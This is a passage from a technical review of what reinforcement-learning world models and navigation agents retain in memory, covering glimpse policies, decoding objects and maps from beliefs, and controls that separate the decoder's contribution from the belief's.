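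| 11,000 | The agent | The agent is improving, while walls and goal have got worse |
| 19,000 | Briefly back to the goal and walls | Walls, agent and goal are right together, but enemies are misplaced |
| 21,000 | The enemy, once it has found it | Enemies are the main remaining error |

Glimpses focus on walls first because walls fill many adjacent cells, so a window over a badly drawn wall reliably uncovers a lot of error at once. As the map learns to retain walls, glimpses of them earn less reward. At around 10,000 iterations, the agent itself becomes the best source of reward because the map still predicts its movements poorly. At the peak, more than 70% of glimpses contain the agent.

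While the window stays on the agent, the errors for walls and goal rise again, because the map is trained on fewer examples of them and partly loses its ability to represent them. A reconstruction at 11,000 iterations would suggest that the system had trouble with walls, even though it had drawn them better thousands of iterations earlier. The map doesn't represent all three types of object at once until shortly before 20,000 iterations, when the window moves to the enemies.

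Sahni and Isbell conjecture that this order of learning, which nobody programmed, explains why their reconstructions are better than those of the other policies. Their table doesn't show whether this is right, because the error-seeking window chose the glimpses during both training and testing. Its advantage might come from a better-trained memory or from better glimpses during the test. Training the memory with one window policy and testing it with another could separate the two explanations.

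In *FoAViS*, Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026) made such a swap with a different system, which classifies and segments still images from a series of glimpses. They trained some models together with a learned policy for choosing the glimpses and others on glimpses at random locations. The models trained on random locations did worse even when they were tested with the learned policy's glimpses. This supports the conjecture that the choice of glimpses shapes what a model learns as well as what it sees. Because the images contained no motion, however, the experiment provides little evidence about learning to predict enemies.

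Better glimpses can also help without any such training. Fry and colleagues trained their model on glimpses at random positions, but it segmented objects in video better when the test glimpses were centred on the objects. So both explanations of Sahni and Isbell's result remain plausible, and both may be true.

### Why the agent can be tracked unseen

In the episode displayed for iteration 19,000, the agent first appears in the window at step 8 and almost never appears there again, yet the reconstruction keeps showing its exact position. This is possible because the step operation receives the agent's actions. If the agent was in column 3 and has since moved right twice, it is in column 5 unless a wall stopped it. The map also includes the walls, so the agent's position can be worked out without guessing.

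The map receives no such information about the enemies' moves. As in the four-cell corridor, one glimpse does not show which way an enemy is heading, so the memory needs at least two. Predicting a bounce also requires the wall's position. This is another reason, besides the size of the reward, for enemies to come later than walls.

In PhysEnv, a randomly placed window covers any given spot about once in 16 steps, and twice in a row about once in 256. The step operation therefore gets few chances to compare an enemy's position at one moment with its position at the next. In the displayed reconstructions, the random-window memory leaves streaks and blurs where moving objects last appeared in the window. Sahni and Isbell explain that the memory has not learned to update the objects' positions properly. The streaks suggest that the map has recorded that something was there but lacks a good model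 of where it went. The error per pixel does not reveal this problem, and the random window came second by that measure.

A reconstruction can also show an object without any glimpse of it in the current episode. Sahni and Isbell's project page, *hard attention control*, describes a PhysEnv episode in which the reconstruction correctly shows the agent's position although the window has never covered it. The agent starts every episode at the same spot, which the networks learned during training, and that spot and the known actions are enough to work out where the agent is. The correct position is therefore not evidence of what the memory retained from this episode's glimpses.

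The same episode includes a wrong guess. The first goal is always in the same place, and the window goes straight to it. After the agent reaches this goal, the reconstruction shows the next one slightly below the old location. The window moves there, but the goal is absent. The reconstruction then shows the goal at the far left, and the next glimpse confirms it. Under Du and Narasimhan's rules, the new goal appears at random, so no earlier glimpse could have revealed its location. The first location shown for it was therefore a guess, though it looked like a memory. The system did treat the guess as something to check, in that the next glimpse went to that spot.

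The successful tracking after step 8, the streaks and the search for the goal are limited evidence, because they come from individual episodes that Sahni and Isbell chose to display. The order from walls to enemies has firmer support because the curves of error by object also show it, but those curves exist only for the gridworld. For PhysEnv, whose motions are more varied, the numerical evidence is a single error over all pixels, which doesn't show how many of the enemies the map tracked.

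### A variant that reproduced its observations and lost the scene

Sahni and Isbell also tried a reward closer to true mutual information. A second network, q, predicts where the window was from the agent's last action and the map before and after the glimpse. The glimpse agent's reward is log q, the log probability that q assigned to the actual location. A surprising glimpse should leave a recognisable mark on the map. For example, if an enemy appears in one corner, the window must have been there.

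In the gridworld, the write error of this variant fell almost to zero, as it had with the original reward, so R could reproduce nearly everything in a glimpse immediately afterward. But the error over the full scene remained high, because the map lost what it had recorded, or failed to update it, once the window moved on.

The two systems would look equally good on write error alone. Only the full-scene error depends on what remains in the map several steps later and on whether S has moved it to the right place.

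The reason the variant fails is less certain. Sahni and Isbell point out that the glimpse agent's reward is noisy because q must rely on a map that is still being learned. Poor glimpses then slow down the map's learning, and the poor map makes the reward worse. The glimpse agent can also earn the highest possible reward by keeping the window in one place, because q can then predict that location perfectly, but the agent learns nothing about the rest of the scene. Sahni and Isbell suggest that extensive tuning might be necessary to avoid this.

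### Did better reconstructions lead to better play?

After training the map and the glimpse agent, Sahni and Isbell froze both and trained the game agent on top of them with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The game agent reads the map directly, without R's pictures, so its score is a partial check on the reconstructions that doesn't depend on the decoder. However, the score can't show which parts of the map the agent relied on.

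In the gridworld, all the window policies led to similar rewards, even though reconstruction error was 3.5 times as high when the window followed the agent as it was with the error-seeking system. Sahni and Isbell think the gridworld is so small, and its enemies so simple, that the task doesn't require an accurate picture of the full state. The object-by-object results show that the map came to hold the walls, agent and goal, and that the window then turned to the enemies, but what these results can mean is limited because an agent could apparently play just as well with a much poorer map.

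In PhysEnv, the agent with the error-seeking window got the most reward of the agents with partial views, though less than an agent that saw the full image. The agent whose window was trained on the game's reward played poorly. The agent whose window followed it failed to learn at all, probably because it had no information about distant enemies or goals. When Sahni and Isbell trained the map, the glimpse agent and the game agent together from scratch, without recorded games, the result was only slightly worse than with a map trained in advance.

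They conclude that the other policies could not learn useful representations with the same memory. That fits PhysEnv but not the gridworld, where those policies supported equally good play. Even in PhysEnv, the reward curves average only five test episodes at a time. The two weaker policies, with reconstruction errors 59% and 128% above the best policy's, also differed from it both in what the agent had seen and in how well the map had modelled those observations. The random window would have been a closer comparison, since it surveys the whole scene and its error was only 18% above the best, but the PhysEnv reward results do not include it.

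## What decides which objects an agent models and which it leaves out?

In Sahni and Isbell's gridworld, the memory map captured the walls before the enemies because the window could uncover more error in badly drawn walls than in badly drawn enemies. Learned beliefs in general may likewise keep information about an object only to the extent that losing it would raise the training loss, so they can leave out an object even when it is visible.

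An ordinary object may contribute very little to a network's prediction error, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network predicts the next 84 × 84-pixel camera frame, and an object covering 100 of the 7,056 pixels comes back into view once every 20 steps. If the network retains no information about the object, it gets at most 100/7,056 × 1/20, or about 0.07%, of all its pixels wrong. Now suppose that touching the object sends the agent back to its starting point, and that this happens once every 100 steps. If the network fails to predict the jump, it gets the whole frame wrong each time, or 1% of all pixels. The object looks the same in both cases, but ignoring it causes about 14 times as many pixel errors in the second.

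### Objects that change what the agent sees next

Guo and colleagues tested this contrast after a first experiment in which most objects were missing from the belief. They recorded an agent moving at random through simulated 3D environments and trained networks to summarise its first-person images and actions in a vector of 512 numbers. A decoder with two hidden layers then estimated positions from this vector.

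Guo and colleagues compared three training objectives. In frame prediction, the network outputs the next image. In contrastive predictive coding, it has to tell a real future image from a randomly chosen one. The third objective is the same contrastive task, but the network also receives the actions the agent takes in the meantime. For both contrastive tasks, they trained some networks to look one step ahead and others up to 30 steps ahead. The table gives the decoder's loss on new episodes for frame prediction and for the contrastive task with actions and 30 steps.

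| Environment | Placement of objects | Agent's position: frame prediction | Agent's position: contrastive | Objects: frame prediction | Objects: contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First room | Same in every episode | 0.118 | 0.240 | 0.043 | 0.040 |
| Second room | Random | 0.517 | 0.689 | 0.484 | 0.484 |
| Maze | Random | 0.178 | 0.182 | 0.322 | 0.323 |
| Outdoor terrain | Depends on the map, one of a finite set | 1.831 | 1.589 | 0.181 | 0.139 |

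The losses for position and for objects are on different scales. For objects, the decoder made a separate yes-or-no estimate for every cell. For the agent's position, it chose one of the 360 combinations of grid cell and heading in each room, so a uniform guess would have a loss of ln 360, or about 5.9. The position losses are far below that, though the decoder had help because it also received the agent's starting position and heading.

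Guo and colleagues conclude that the beliefs held no information about where randomly placed objects were. In the second room, all five networks had object losses between 0.481 and 0.498, even though their position losses ranged from 0.482 to 2.274. In the maze, the object losses were between 0.322 and 0.330. Losses would be this similar if every decoder relied only on how often a cell contains an object.

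The low object losses in the first room are misleading for a different reason. The objects there never move between episodes, so a decoder can learn their positions during its own training and output them whatever the belief contains. Guo and colleagues think the decoder probably memorised them. On the terrain, they think the belief identified the agent's map and the decoder supplied the object positions for that map. The losses fit this account. In the first room, all five networks scored between 0.040 and 0.049, as if the belief made no difference. On the terrain, the losses ranged from 0.131 to 0.312, and the contrastive networks that predicted only one step ahead did worst. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each network had only two runs and the results varied widely between them.

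To find out why the randomly placed objects were missing, Guo and colleagues built two versions of a small square room. Each contained two different-looking objects, placed at random in every episode. The objects were inert in one version, while in the other, touching an object teleported the agent back to its starting point. The table gives the loss for the objects' positions.

| Training objective | Inert objects | Teleporting objects | Reduction |
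|---|---|---|---|
| Frame prediction | 0.148 ± 0.003 | 0.108 ± 0.014 | 27% |
| Contrastive, 30 steps | 0.168 ± 0.001 | 0.137 ± 0.017 | 18% |
| Contrastive with actions, 30 steps | 0.164 ± 0.002 | 0.086 ± 0.020 | 48% |

The decoded pictures help explain these averages. The decoder located inert objects only while the agent was looking at them, but it still located teleporting objects after the agent had turned away and moved elsewhere. When the agent had seen only one of the two, its belief also reflected uncertainty about the other.

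Besides increasing the penalty for forgetting, teleporting gives the network information that an inert object does not. When the agent suddenly finds itself back at the start, it can infer that an object stood where it had just been. Teleporting also changes where the agent spends its time and therefore what it sees. But the three objectives' gains differ by more than a factor of two. If this extra information were the whole explanation, the gains should have been about equal, since the agent moved at random whichever network was learning.

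What each objective requires may also explain the size of its gain. To predict an image 30 steps ahead from a known sequence of actions, a network must predict whether the agent will run into an object, so it needs the object's position. Without the actions, it can't predict the agent's path, so the position is less useful. Frame prediction is only one step ahead, and by then the agent is often close enough to see the object anyway. This explanation fits the order of the gains, but Guo and colleagues don't test it separately.

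Training on reward can select information in the same way. Lambrechts and colleagues found that their reward-trained networks gained information about relevant variables and lost information about irrelevant ones. Both trends continued long after the agent's behaviour had become optimal. An agent that already plays perfectly may therefore still hold information that further training would remove, and two agents with identical scores can hold different information in their beliefs.

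### Maps of a random city

An object's effect on the training loss depends on how far ahead the network has to predict. In principle, one step is enough. If zₜ is the learned belief and oₜ the observation at step t, then, leaving out the actions,

p(oₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₂, … | zₜ) = p(oₜ₊₁ | zₜ) · p(oₜ₊₂ | zₜ₊₁) · …

where each new belief follows from the previous one and the latest observation. A network that predicts every next observation perfectly can therefore predict the whole future.

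Gregor and colleagues explain why this argument fails in practice. In a realistic scene, the last few frames determine the next one almost completely, so the loss hardly changes if the belief contains nothing older, and training does little to improve the belief. But a frame many steps ahead may show a street that the agent left long ago, and the network needs the layout to predict that frame.

One experiment used a simulated city whose buildings were boxes, random in number and colour. The agent walked between random locations under a fixed policy and saw the city only from the ground. During training, the network rolled its belief forward from actions alone for up to 1, 2, 3, 6 or 12 steps, then predicted the frame at that point. One decoder estimated the agent's position from the belief, and another drew a map of the city from above. Neither decoder affected the belief. In the best cases,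 each building appeared on the decoded map when the agent first saw it and stayed there after the agent turned away.

Gregor and colleagues compared three objectives. The contrastive one was Guo and colleagues' task with actions. The deterministic model output a single predicted frame. The generative model learned a probability distribution over frames, from which it could draw different samples. Longer roll-forwards improved both position and map for all three, up to a certain length, but otherwise the objectives led to quite different beliefs:

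- The contrastive objective gave the most accurate position at every roll-forward length, but poor maps.
- The generative objective gave the best maps, and its maps improved most as the roll-forward grew longer.
- The deterministic objective gained less from longer roll-forwards.

The contrastive network had to tell the right frame from other frames in the same sequence and from frames in other episodes, and neither comparison requires a map. Gregor and colleagues suggest that an accurate position is very useful for the first, because frames from one walk differ mainly in where the agent stands. For the second, a few colours may be enough, since every city looks different.

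The information a contrastive network retains therefore depends on the wrong answers it has to reject. Guo and colleagues drew each wrong image at random from a batch of 64 recordings, so only about one in 64 came from the same recording as the right image. The network could usually reject the wrong image without encoding the agent's exact position. This may partly explain why their contrastive networks that predicted one step ahead located the agent so badly, with losses above 2 in the second room.

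The deterministic model has a different weakness. The further ahead it predicts, the more futures are possible, and a model that must output a single frame does best by averaging them. A detailed map may barely improve that blurred average. A generative model can give each possible future its own probability, so every detail it has captured about the city improves its score. For this reason, Gregor and colleagues had predicted that the deterministic model would gain less from long roll-forwards.

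A generative objective can also fail to shape the belief at all, because a powerful image generator can learn to produce plausible city frames without using the belief. The loss then no longer depends on the belief, so the gradient that should improve the belief is close to zero. Gregor and colleagues ran into this problem with several generators before they found one that worked. They also had to choose how closely generated frames should match real ones, and the decoded maps were best at an intermediate setting. The contents of a belief therefore depend on both the objective and whether its gradient reaches the belief.

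Gregor and colleagues' map error fell from about 160 with the contrastive objective and one-step prediction to about 117 with the generative objective, a 12-step roll-forward and an additional memory. Because the prediction length and memory changed too, the drop does not measure the effect of the objective alone.

#### Why a memory that stores everything gave worse maps

The additional memory that worked best, a Kanerva machine, merges new information into what it already stores. The slot memory keeps everything, and its design may explain why its maps were worse.

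The slot memory has room for 1,350 entries of 200 numbers each. The map decoder received only the network's current state and three readings from the memory, each combining at most 50 entries. The readings totaled 600 numbers, selected according to what the network was doing at that moment.

Each entry also describes only part of the city. If the agent sees a red building from the north at step 10 and from the east at step 50, the two views are stored in separate entries. To draw the building once and in the right place, the decoder has to retrieve both views and infer how the agent moved between them. The Kanerva machine can do some of this work when it stores the second view.

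The slot memory may also have had less need for a map. When the agent returns to a street, a network with slots can look up the earlier view and predict the frame from it. Training rewards a good prediction equally whether or not the network has combined its views into a layout. If the network relied on such lookups, the poor maps reflect the training objective as well as the decoder.

#### When the agent also learns from reward

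In another set of experiments, Gregor and colleagues trained the belief together with an agent that learned from reward. In a family of 3D mazes, longer roll-forwards still worked better for decoding maps, but the agent earned no more reward. One possible reason they give is that permanent landmarks on the horizon let the agent find its goal without a map.

They also trained an agent to collect 20 randomly placed blocks in a large natural landscape. The decoded map grew more accurate over an episode, but areas the agent hadn't seen for a while gradually faded, since a belief of limited size can't retain everything.

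### Navigators that cannot see

The agents so far had an objective that rewarded prediction, and most had cameras. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) tested whether reward alone can produce a map in an agent that can't see. Their agent moves through 3D replicas of real houses and has to reach a point given only by its coordinates relative to the start. It has no camera or touch sensor and senses only its own movement, so it detects a wall when it tries to walk forward and doesn't move as expected. The agent earns reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it, and receives a small penalty for every step.

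After about two billion steps of training, the agent reached its goal in 95.1% of episodes in houses it had never been in. It navigated largely by following walls, and it depended heavily on memory. When Wijmans and colleagues limited the agent to its current observation, it almost never succeeded. Its performance improved as they let it use more past steps, up to about 1,000.

They froze the agent and trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from its final memory, marking each cell within 2.5 metres of the agent's path as free or blocked. For comparison, they moved a network with the same structure but random weights along the trained agent's paths and trained a decoder on its memory too. This control shows how much of the floor plan a decoder can recover from an untrained network's memory of the same observations. They tested both on 5,000 episodes in new houses and measured the overlap between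 the decoded and true floor plans.

| Agent | Score | Trained memory | Untrained memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without vision | Overlap | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| With depth camera | Overlap | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| With depth camera | Balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

For the agent without vision, training more than doubled the overlap. The decoded plans also included places the agent had never visited. For example, when the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor, though the agent had no way of sensing that wall. Wijmans and colleagues point out that such predictions also require knowledge of how houses are usually laid out. Some of that knowledge may be in the decoder, which had been trained on many floor plans.

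Wijmans and colleagues also ran a test that didn't use the decoder. They gave the agent's final memory to another agent without vision and had it repeat the journey from the same start. They measured efficiency with a score that is 100% if the agent always succeeds by the shortest route. The first agent scored 62.9%. The second scored 85.0%, about 13 points more than agents that received an empty memory or the memory of the untrained network. The second agent skipped detours and sometimes cut across areas that the first had never entered. The memory therefore contained usable information about the layout, regardless of the quality of the decoded plans.

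#### What the navigators forget

Wijmans and colleagues trained more decoders to estimate where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier, to see which parts of a journey the memory retains. The average error for positions 100 steps back was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a decoder given the memory from a different journey.

The errors were systematically worse on excursions, in which the agent goes off in one direction and comes back to roughly where it was. Of 216 journeys that the researchers labelled by hand, 62% included at least one excursion, and the average excursion lasted 101 steps. A decoder that drew all previously visited places was also less confident about excursions.

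The claim about training objectives predicts this forgetting. The agent earns reward for approaching the goal, and knowing the inside of a dead end rarely helps it do so. A memory that simply recorded its input should retain a 101-step excursion as well as any other 101 steps, since both supply the same number of observations. The forgetting also explains part of the second agent's success, since a memory without the detours leads it more directly to the goal.

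#### Agents with depth cameras

Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence that an agent with a depth camera has a better map than one without, even though it receives everything the other agent does and much more. The untrained memory did slightly better than the trained one on overlap but worse on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for free and blocked cells.

The two scores can disagree because a map with no information can still have a high overlap. Suppose 43% of the cells are free and overlap counts free cells. A decoder that marks every cell as free then has an overlap of 43%. It is right about all the free cells and none of the blocked ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. The untrained memory's overlap of 42.9% and balanced accuracy of 53.1% would fit a decoder that did little more than this. If so, balanced accuracy is the more informative score,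 and it suggests that the trained memory held some information about the layout, but not much that the decoder could extract. The researchers tested the two kinds of agent in different sets of houses, so their overlaps are not comparable.

Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution. An agent that can see a wall can avoid it without remembering where it is. They add that such an agent might keep a sparser record, such as which places connect to which, and get the details from its camera. Evidence from other navigators with vision fits this idea. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, found information about which locations the agent could reach, whether the target was visible and how far the agent had come from its start. All of this helps the agent choose its next move without requiring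 a floor plan.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of vision, because the agent with the depth camera was an existing network with a different design and different training data. That agent also navigated almost perfectly, which ruled out the memory transplant because a second agent would have had almost no room to improve.

Where an agent stores its knowledge also depends on its training environment. Wijmans and colleagues trained blind agents in a single house with fixed coordinates. The agents learned nearly perfect shortest paths there but failed completely in a new house, so they had presumably stored the first house's layout in their weights. Their memory would then need to hold little more than their position and goal, and a floor plan decoded from that memory could come from the decoder's own training, as in Guo and colleagues' first room.

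### Evidence from newer world models

Recent studies mostly examine objects in the camera's view, so they test what a network selects from an image more than what it remembers. The survey *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) gives the common view that a network trained only to reproduce observations may keep irrelevant detail, while one trained on reward better preserves the information needed for planning.

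Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, apply this argument to small objects, which hardly affect a pixel-by-pixel loss. They removed the image decoder from DreamerV3 and trained the belief to match a compressed encoding of the image, with as little redundancy as possible between its components. The resulting agent performed about as well as DreamerV3 on standard control tasks and substantially better on versions with much smaller targets. They infer that the belief holds more information about the target, but better behaviour scores alone can't establish this.

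The advantage does not carry over to every setting. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared Morihira and colleagues' objective with image reconstruction and a third alternative, using agents that explored without any task. When these agents later solved tasks from images, the models that reconstructed images generally did better, including in Craftax, a game about gathering resources and crafting tools.

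A difference in training may explain the conflict. In Morihira and colleagues' agent, reward prediction also shapes the belief, so the network can learn that the small target matters. In Keller and colleagues' agents, no task reward reached the world model during exploration, so nothing indicated which objects would matter later, and keeping as much of the image as possible was reasonable. Neither study tests this explanation, but it is consistent with the claim that what a belief captures depends on its training objective.

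Decoded states give more direct evidence. *ALPS* (2026) trained image encoders with four objectives and then left some of them out. Leaving out image reconstruction made reconstructed images much less accurate, but it cut the error in decoding the state of a robot task by 4% for the present and by 13% for three seconds ahead. Keeping only the contrastive objective, however, raised the error for three seconds ahead by 8.5%. Leaving out reconstruction therefore helped only when other objectives preserved the relevant information.

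Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026) show the clearest limit on the claim in *FF-JEPA*. They trained world models with four objectives and used a linear decoder to recover the state of objects other than the agent. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than guessing the average. The two environments were PushT, which has a T-shaped block, and LIBERO-Goal, where a robot arm carries out ten tasks in a kitchen.

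| Training objective | Object score, PushT | Target covered, PushT | Object score, LIBERO-Goal | Tasks solved, LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread information evenly (SIGReg) | 0.97 | 82% | −0.61 | 6.8% |
| Reveal the action taken | 0.63 | 48% | 0.57 | 89.0% |
| Change smoothly over time | 0.54 | 71% | 0.42 | 66.0% |
| General image features, not trained further | 0.78 | 53% | 0.45 | 81.5% |

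SIGReg gave the best object score in PushT and by far the worst in the kitchen environment. The objective doesn't give extra weight to information related to actions. In PushT, hardly anything changes except the pusher and the block, so a belief that captures whatever varies will include the block. In a kitchen with a moving arm and several objects, much more varies, and the relevant object may be only a small part of what the belief captures. This reading goes beyond what Masip and colleagues tested, but it suggests that which objects a belief includes depends on what else varies in the training data as well as on the objective.

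Because the decoder was linear, these scores also depend on how a belief encodes its information. *GOLeWM* (2026) shows this within a single network, which represents a scene both as several vectors that tend to specialise in different objects and as one combined vector. In all three training runs, a linear decoder recovered the pusher's position and the block's position and angle more accurately from the separate vectors than from the combined one.

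Some properties are hard to recover whatever the training objective. *LeWorldModel* (2026) found that a decoder could draw increasingly complete scenes from the beliefs of its model, LeWM, as training progressed, although LeWM was never trained to reproduce images. But in a task with a robot arm and a cube, the cube's orientation was difficult to decode from LeWM and from the two models it was compared with. Orientation was missing or inaccessible in all three, even though they had learned in different ways.

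## Does the picture come from the belief or from the decoder?

A successful reconstruction shows what the belief and the decoder can produce together. Guo and colleagues' decoder could draw objects that stood in the same place in every episode, probably because it had memorised them, so the belief may not have contained them. Several experiments include comparisons that separate the decoder's contribution from the belief's.

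### How a decoder adds content of its own

A decoder trained on thousands of scenes learns what those scenes have in common. If every maze has walls around its edge, the decoder will draw them there whatever belief it receives.

A decoder can also work out facts that aren't explicit in the belief. Suppose an agent in the four-cell corridor stores only its last sighting: the enemy was in cell 2, heading right, one step ago. The decoder's training examples pair this belief with the enemy's true position, cell 3, so the decoder learns to add one cell per step. Its picture then shows the enemy in cell 3, although the agent's world model never updated its position. The belief contains enough information to locate the enemy, but the decoder, not the world model, worked out the movement.

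In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if a representation preserves all of its input, a powerful enough decoder with enough training data can learn any task from it.

Some decoders end in an image generator or a simulator, which also supplies the scene's appearance. Such a renderer produces a complete, tidy scene from any input, even one unrelated to the true scene.

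### A robot hand that cannot see

In *Learning Awareness Models*, Amos, Dinh and colleagues (2018) tested whether a simulated robot hand would learn to model an object it could only feel. The hand has 13 motors and no camera. At each step, its sensors give 132 readings: the positions and velocities of 22 joints, the position, velocity and force of each motor, 30 accelerations in the fingers and 19 pressures on the inside of the hand. In each episode, a box, cylinder or ellipsoid of random size and orientation lies under the hand. A fixed program closes the hand around the object and reopens it three times.

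Amos and colleagues trained a world model to predict the readings up to 30 steps ahead, given the motor commands. The training data contained no information about the object beyond its effects on the hand. But the fingers stop at different angles around a box than around a cylinder, so the model has to retain information from the first grasp to predict the second while the hand is open. They then froze the model and trained a decoder to classify the shape at every step. They were most interested in the steps when the hand is open, because even a simple network should be able to identify the shape from the readings during a firm grasp.

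For comparison, they trained three other networks to identify the object's shape directly from the readings. One received only the current readings. Even as the hand opens, these contain some information about the object it held, because the joints start from the angles at which the object stopped them. If this network had matched the decoder, the decoder's success would not have been evidence of memory.

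Another was a recurrent network that received all the readings so far and was trained on the shape from the start. It estimated how much the readings revealed about the shape at each step. Without it, a wrong answer from the decoder could mean either that the model had forgotten the shape or that the hand had not yet felt enough of the object to tell.

The remaining network had the same recurrent structure, but Amos and colleagues left its input and recurrent weights at their random starting values and trained only the rest. Even random recurrent connections retain some information about earlier inputs, and a trained output layer can learn to use it. This network therefore shows how well a decoder can do with a memory that has learned nothing about hands or objects.

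In 5,000 test episodes, the frozen belief reliably preserved the object's shape over time, even when the hand was no longer touching it. Amos and colleagues conclude from the comparison with the random network that having some memory is not enough to explain this.

None of these comparisons tests whether the decoder worked out the shape by itself. A belief that stored only the angles at which the fingers last stopped would be enough to predict the next grasp, and a decoder could learn to translate those angles into "box" or "cylinder". The experiment shows that the belief retained enough information to distinguish the three shapes by how the hand grips them, which may be much less than a model of a box.

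Amos and colleagues also tested the model without a shape decoder, by having a planner choose motor commands using only the model's predicted readings. When the planner's goal was to maximise pressure on the fingertips, the hand tended to grasp the object, although it often made a tight fist and pressed its fingertips into its own palm instead. When the goal was to make the predicted readings as certain as possible, the hand consistently pulled away from the object. The model must have contained some information about the object's presence, since the planner had no other source of that information. These results don't show whether the model also captured the object's shape.

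#### The test on a real hand

The researchers repeated the decoding experiment with a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a robotic hand with 24 joints. They fixed a soft foam wedge to a turntable with 255 possible orientations, and the decoder had to estimate the wedge's orientation. Over two days they recorded 1,140 episodes, each with two grasps. They trained on 1,093 and tested on the 47 from a separate session.

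They report that the decoder could recover the orientation from the frozen belief, and they compared it with a decoder that received the sensor readings directly. The comparison tests whether the belief adds anything to those readings, but not whether an untrained memory would have done as well. The ground truth was also less reliable than in a simulator, because the hand sometimes turned the wedge by 10 to 20 degrees during an episode and the recorded orientation did not include this change. A decoder that tracked the wedge perfectly would therefore have been penalized.

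### How much of a maze can a decoder draw without a memory?

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduced Memory Maze, a set of randomly generated mazes for testing memory. The agent sees the maze in first person. The border of its image has the colour of the object it must find next, and it earns a point each time it touches that object. The walls and objects stay in place for the whole episode, so an agent that remembers where they are can take the shortest path.

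For the decoding test, Pasukonis and colleagues recorded 30,000 episodes of 1,000 steps with a scripted agent and held out 1,000 of the episodes. They trained several world models on the recordings, froze them, and trained decoders to draw the walls or locate the objects. They scored only the second half of each episode, after the agent had explored the maze. The best model was the one used by DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, with its training changed so that it carried its memory over from one training batch to the next instead of starting afresh every 48 steps.

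| What the decoder works from | Wall tiles right, 9 × 9 | Wall tiles right, 15 × 15 | Object error, 9 × 9 | Object error, 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the average training maze) | 80.8% | 78.3% | 23.9 | 64.8 |
| The current view | 84.1% | 78.7% | 17.2 | 56.2 |
| The best model's frozen belief | 94.0% | 80.5% | 6.2 | 33.8 |
| A memory trained on the answers | 99.7% | 88.5% | 0.3 | 9.2 |

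Object error is the mean squared error of the estimated positions, so lower is better.

A decoder that always outputs the average maze gets about 80.8% of the tiles right, because relatively few tiles differ between mazes, so a map with 94% of its tiles right is weaker evidence of memory than it seems. Of the 81 tiles in a 9 × 9 maze, the average maze gets about 65 right, a decoder given only the current view gets 68, and a decoder given the belief gets 76. The belief therefore adds about eight correct tiles, which removes 62% of the errors made with the current view alone.

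In the 15 × 15 maze, the decoder gets about 181 of the 225 tiles right (80.5%), compared with 177 from the current view alone. Almost the whole map therefore comes from the decoder's knowledge of typical mazes and from what the agent is looking at. But the same model's belief did contain useful information about the objects, since it reduced their position error by 40% relative to the current view.

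The last row of the table gives the results for a similar memory trained with the decoder's gradient. Even this memory got only 88.5% of the tiles right in the larger maze, so the low score there may be partly because the task was difficult for this kind of network.

### Bigger decoders and untrained memories

The wall map uses fixed coordinates, which the agent can't know from its own view. Pasukonis and colleagues therefore gave the decoder the agent's true position and heading along with the belief, so the 94% accuracy doesn't show that the belief located the agent on the map. The decoder also has to convert positions relative to the agent into map coordinates, because a wall the agent remembers as two cells ahead belongs in a different tile depending on where the agent stands and which way it faces.

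A linear decoder can't combine the belief and the position in this way, and it performed poorly. Accuracy rose as the researchers added layers, up to four layers of 1,024 units each, and then levelled off. They argue that the plateau justifies their choice of decoder. If a powerful enough network could extract anything from the belief, accuracy should have kept rising. The plateau is reasonable evidence, though it could also mean that the larger decoders needed more data or better training.

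They also trained the four-layer decoder on the beliefs of a world model with random weights. The decoder did only slightly better than predicting the average maze, so it can't reconstruct a maze from just any mix of past observations.

This test is less demanding than it may seem. The current view alone is enough to reach 84.1%, so the untrained model apparently didn't even pass on the current view in a form the decoder could use. A decoder that can't reconstruct the picture from a random memory may still supply much of the picture itself when the memory is well organised.

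How much a decoder can extract from an untrained network varies widely. In Wijmans and colleagues' experiments, decoding from the untrained memory worked much worse than decoding from the trained one for agents without vision, but not for the agent with a depth camera. An untrained network can rival a trained one when its inputs nearly determine the answer and its random connections keep those inputs in a form the decoder can read. If the connections scramble the inputs, almost any trained network will do better.

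### What happened when the agent trained on object positions

The decoder can cause an imperfect reconstruction, so Pasukonis and colleagues looked for evidence that the agents lacked information. They trained Dreamer agents with an additional loss for decoding the objects' positions, and this time let its gradient change the world model. If the belief had already contained the positions in a form the agent could use, the extra training should have made little difference to the reward.

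The table shows the average points per episode. Its last column is for a much newer agent from *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026).

| Maze | Dreamer | Dreamer, also trained on object positions | Human player | Newer agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | 33.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 | 33.8 |
| 11 × 11 | 31.4 | 44.5 | 44.3 | 52.4 |
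| 13 × 13 | 21.4 | 37.3 | 55.5 | 63.0 |
| 15 × 15 | 5.6 | 14.7 | 67.7 | 54.1 |

In the smallest maze, Dreamer already scored close to the 34.8 points of an agent that knows the whole layout, so it had little room to improve. In the three larger mazes, the extra training increased the reward by 42%, 74% and 160%. Pasukonis and colleagues conclude that memory was limiting the agents' performance. This fits the large object errors measured with the decoder in the 15 × 15 maze, although the extra loss might also have helped in other ways, perhaps by giving the world model a clearer learning signal early on.

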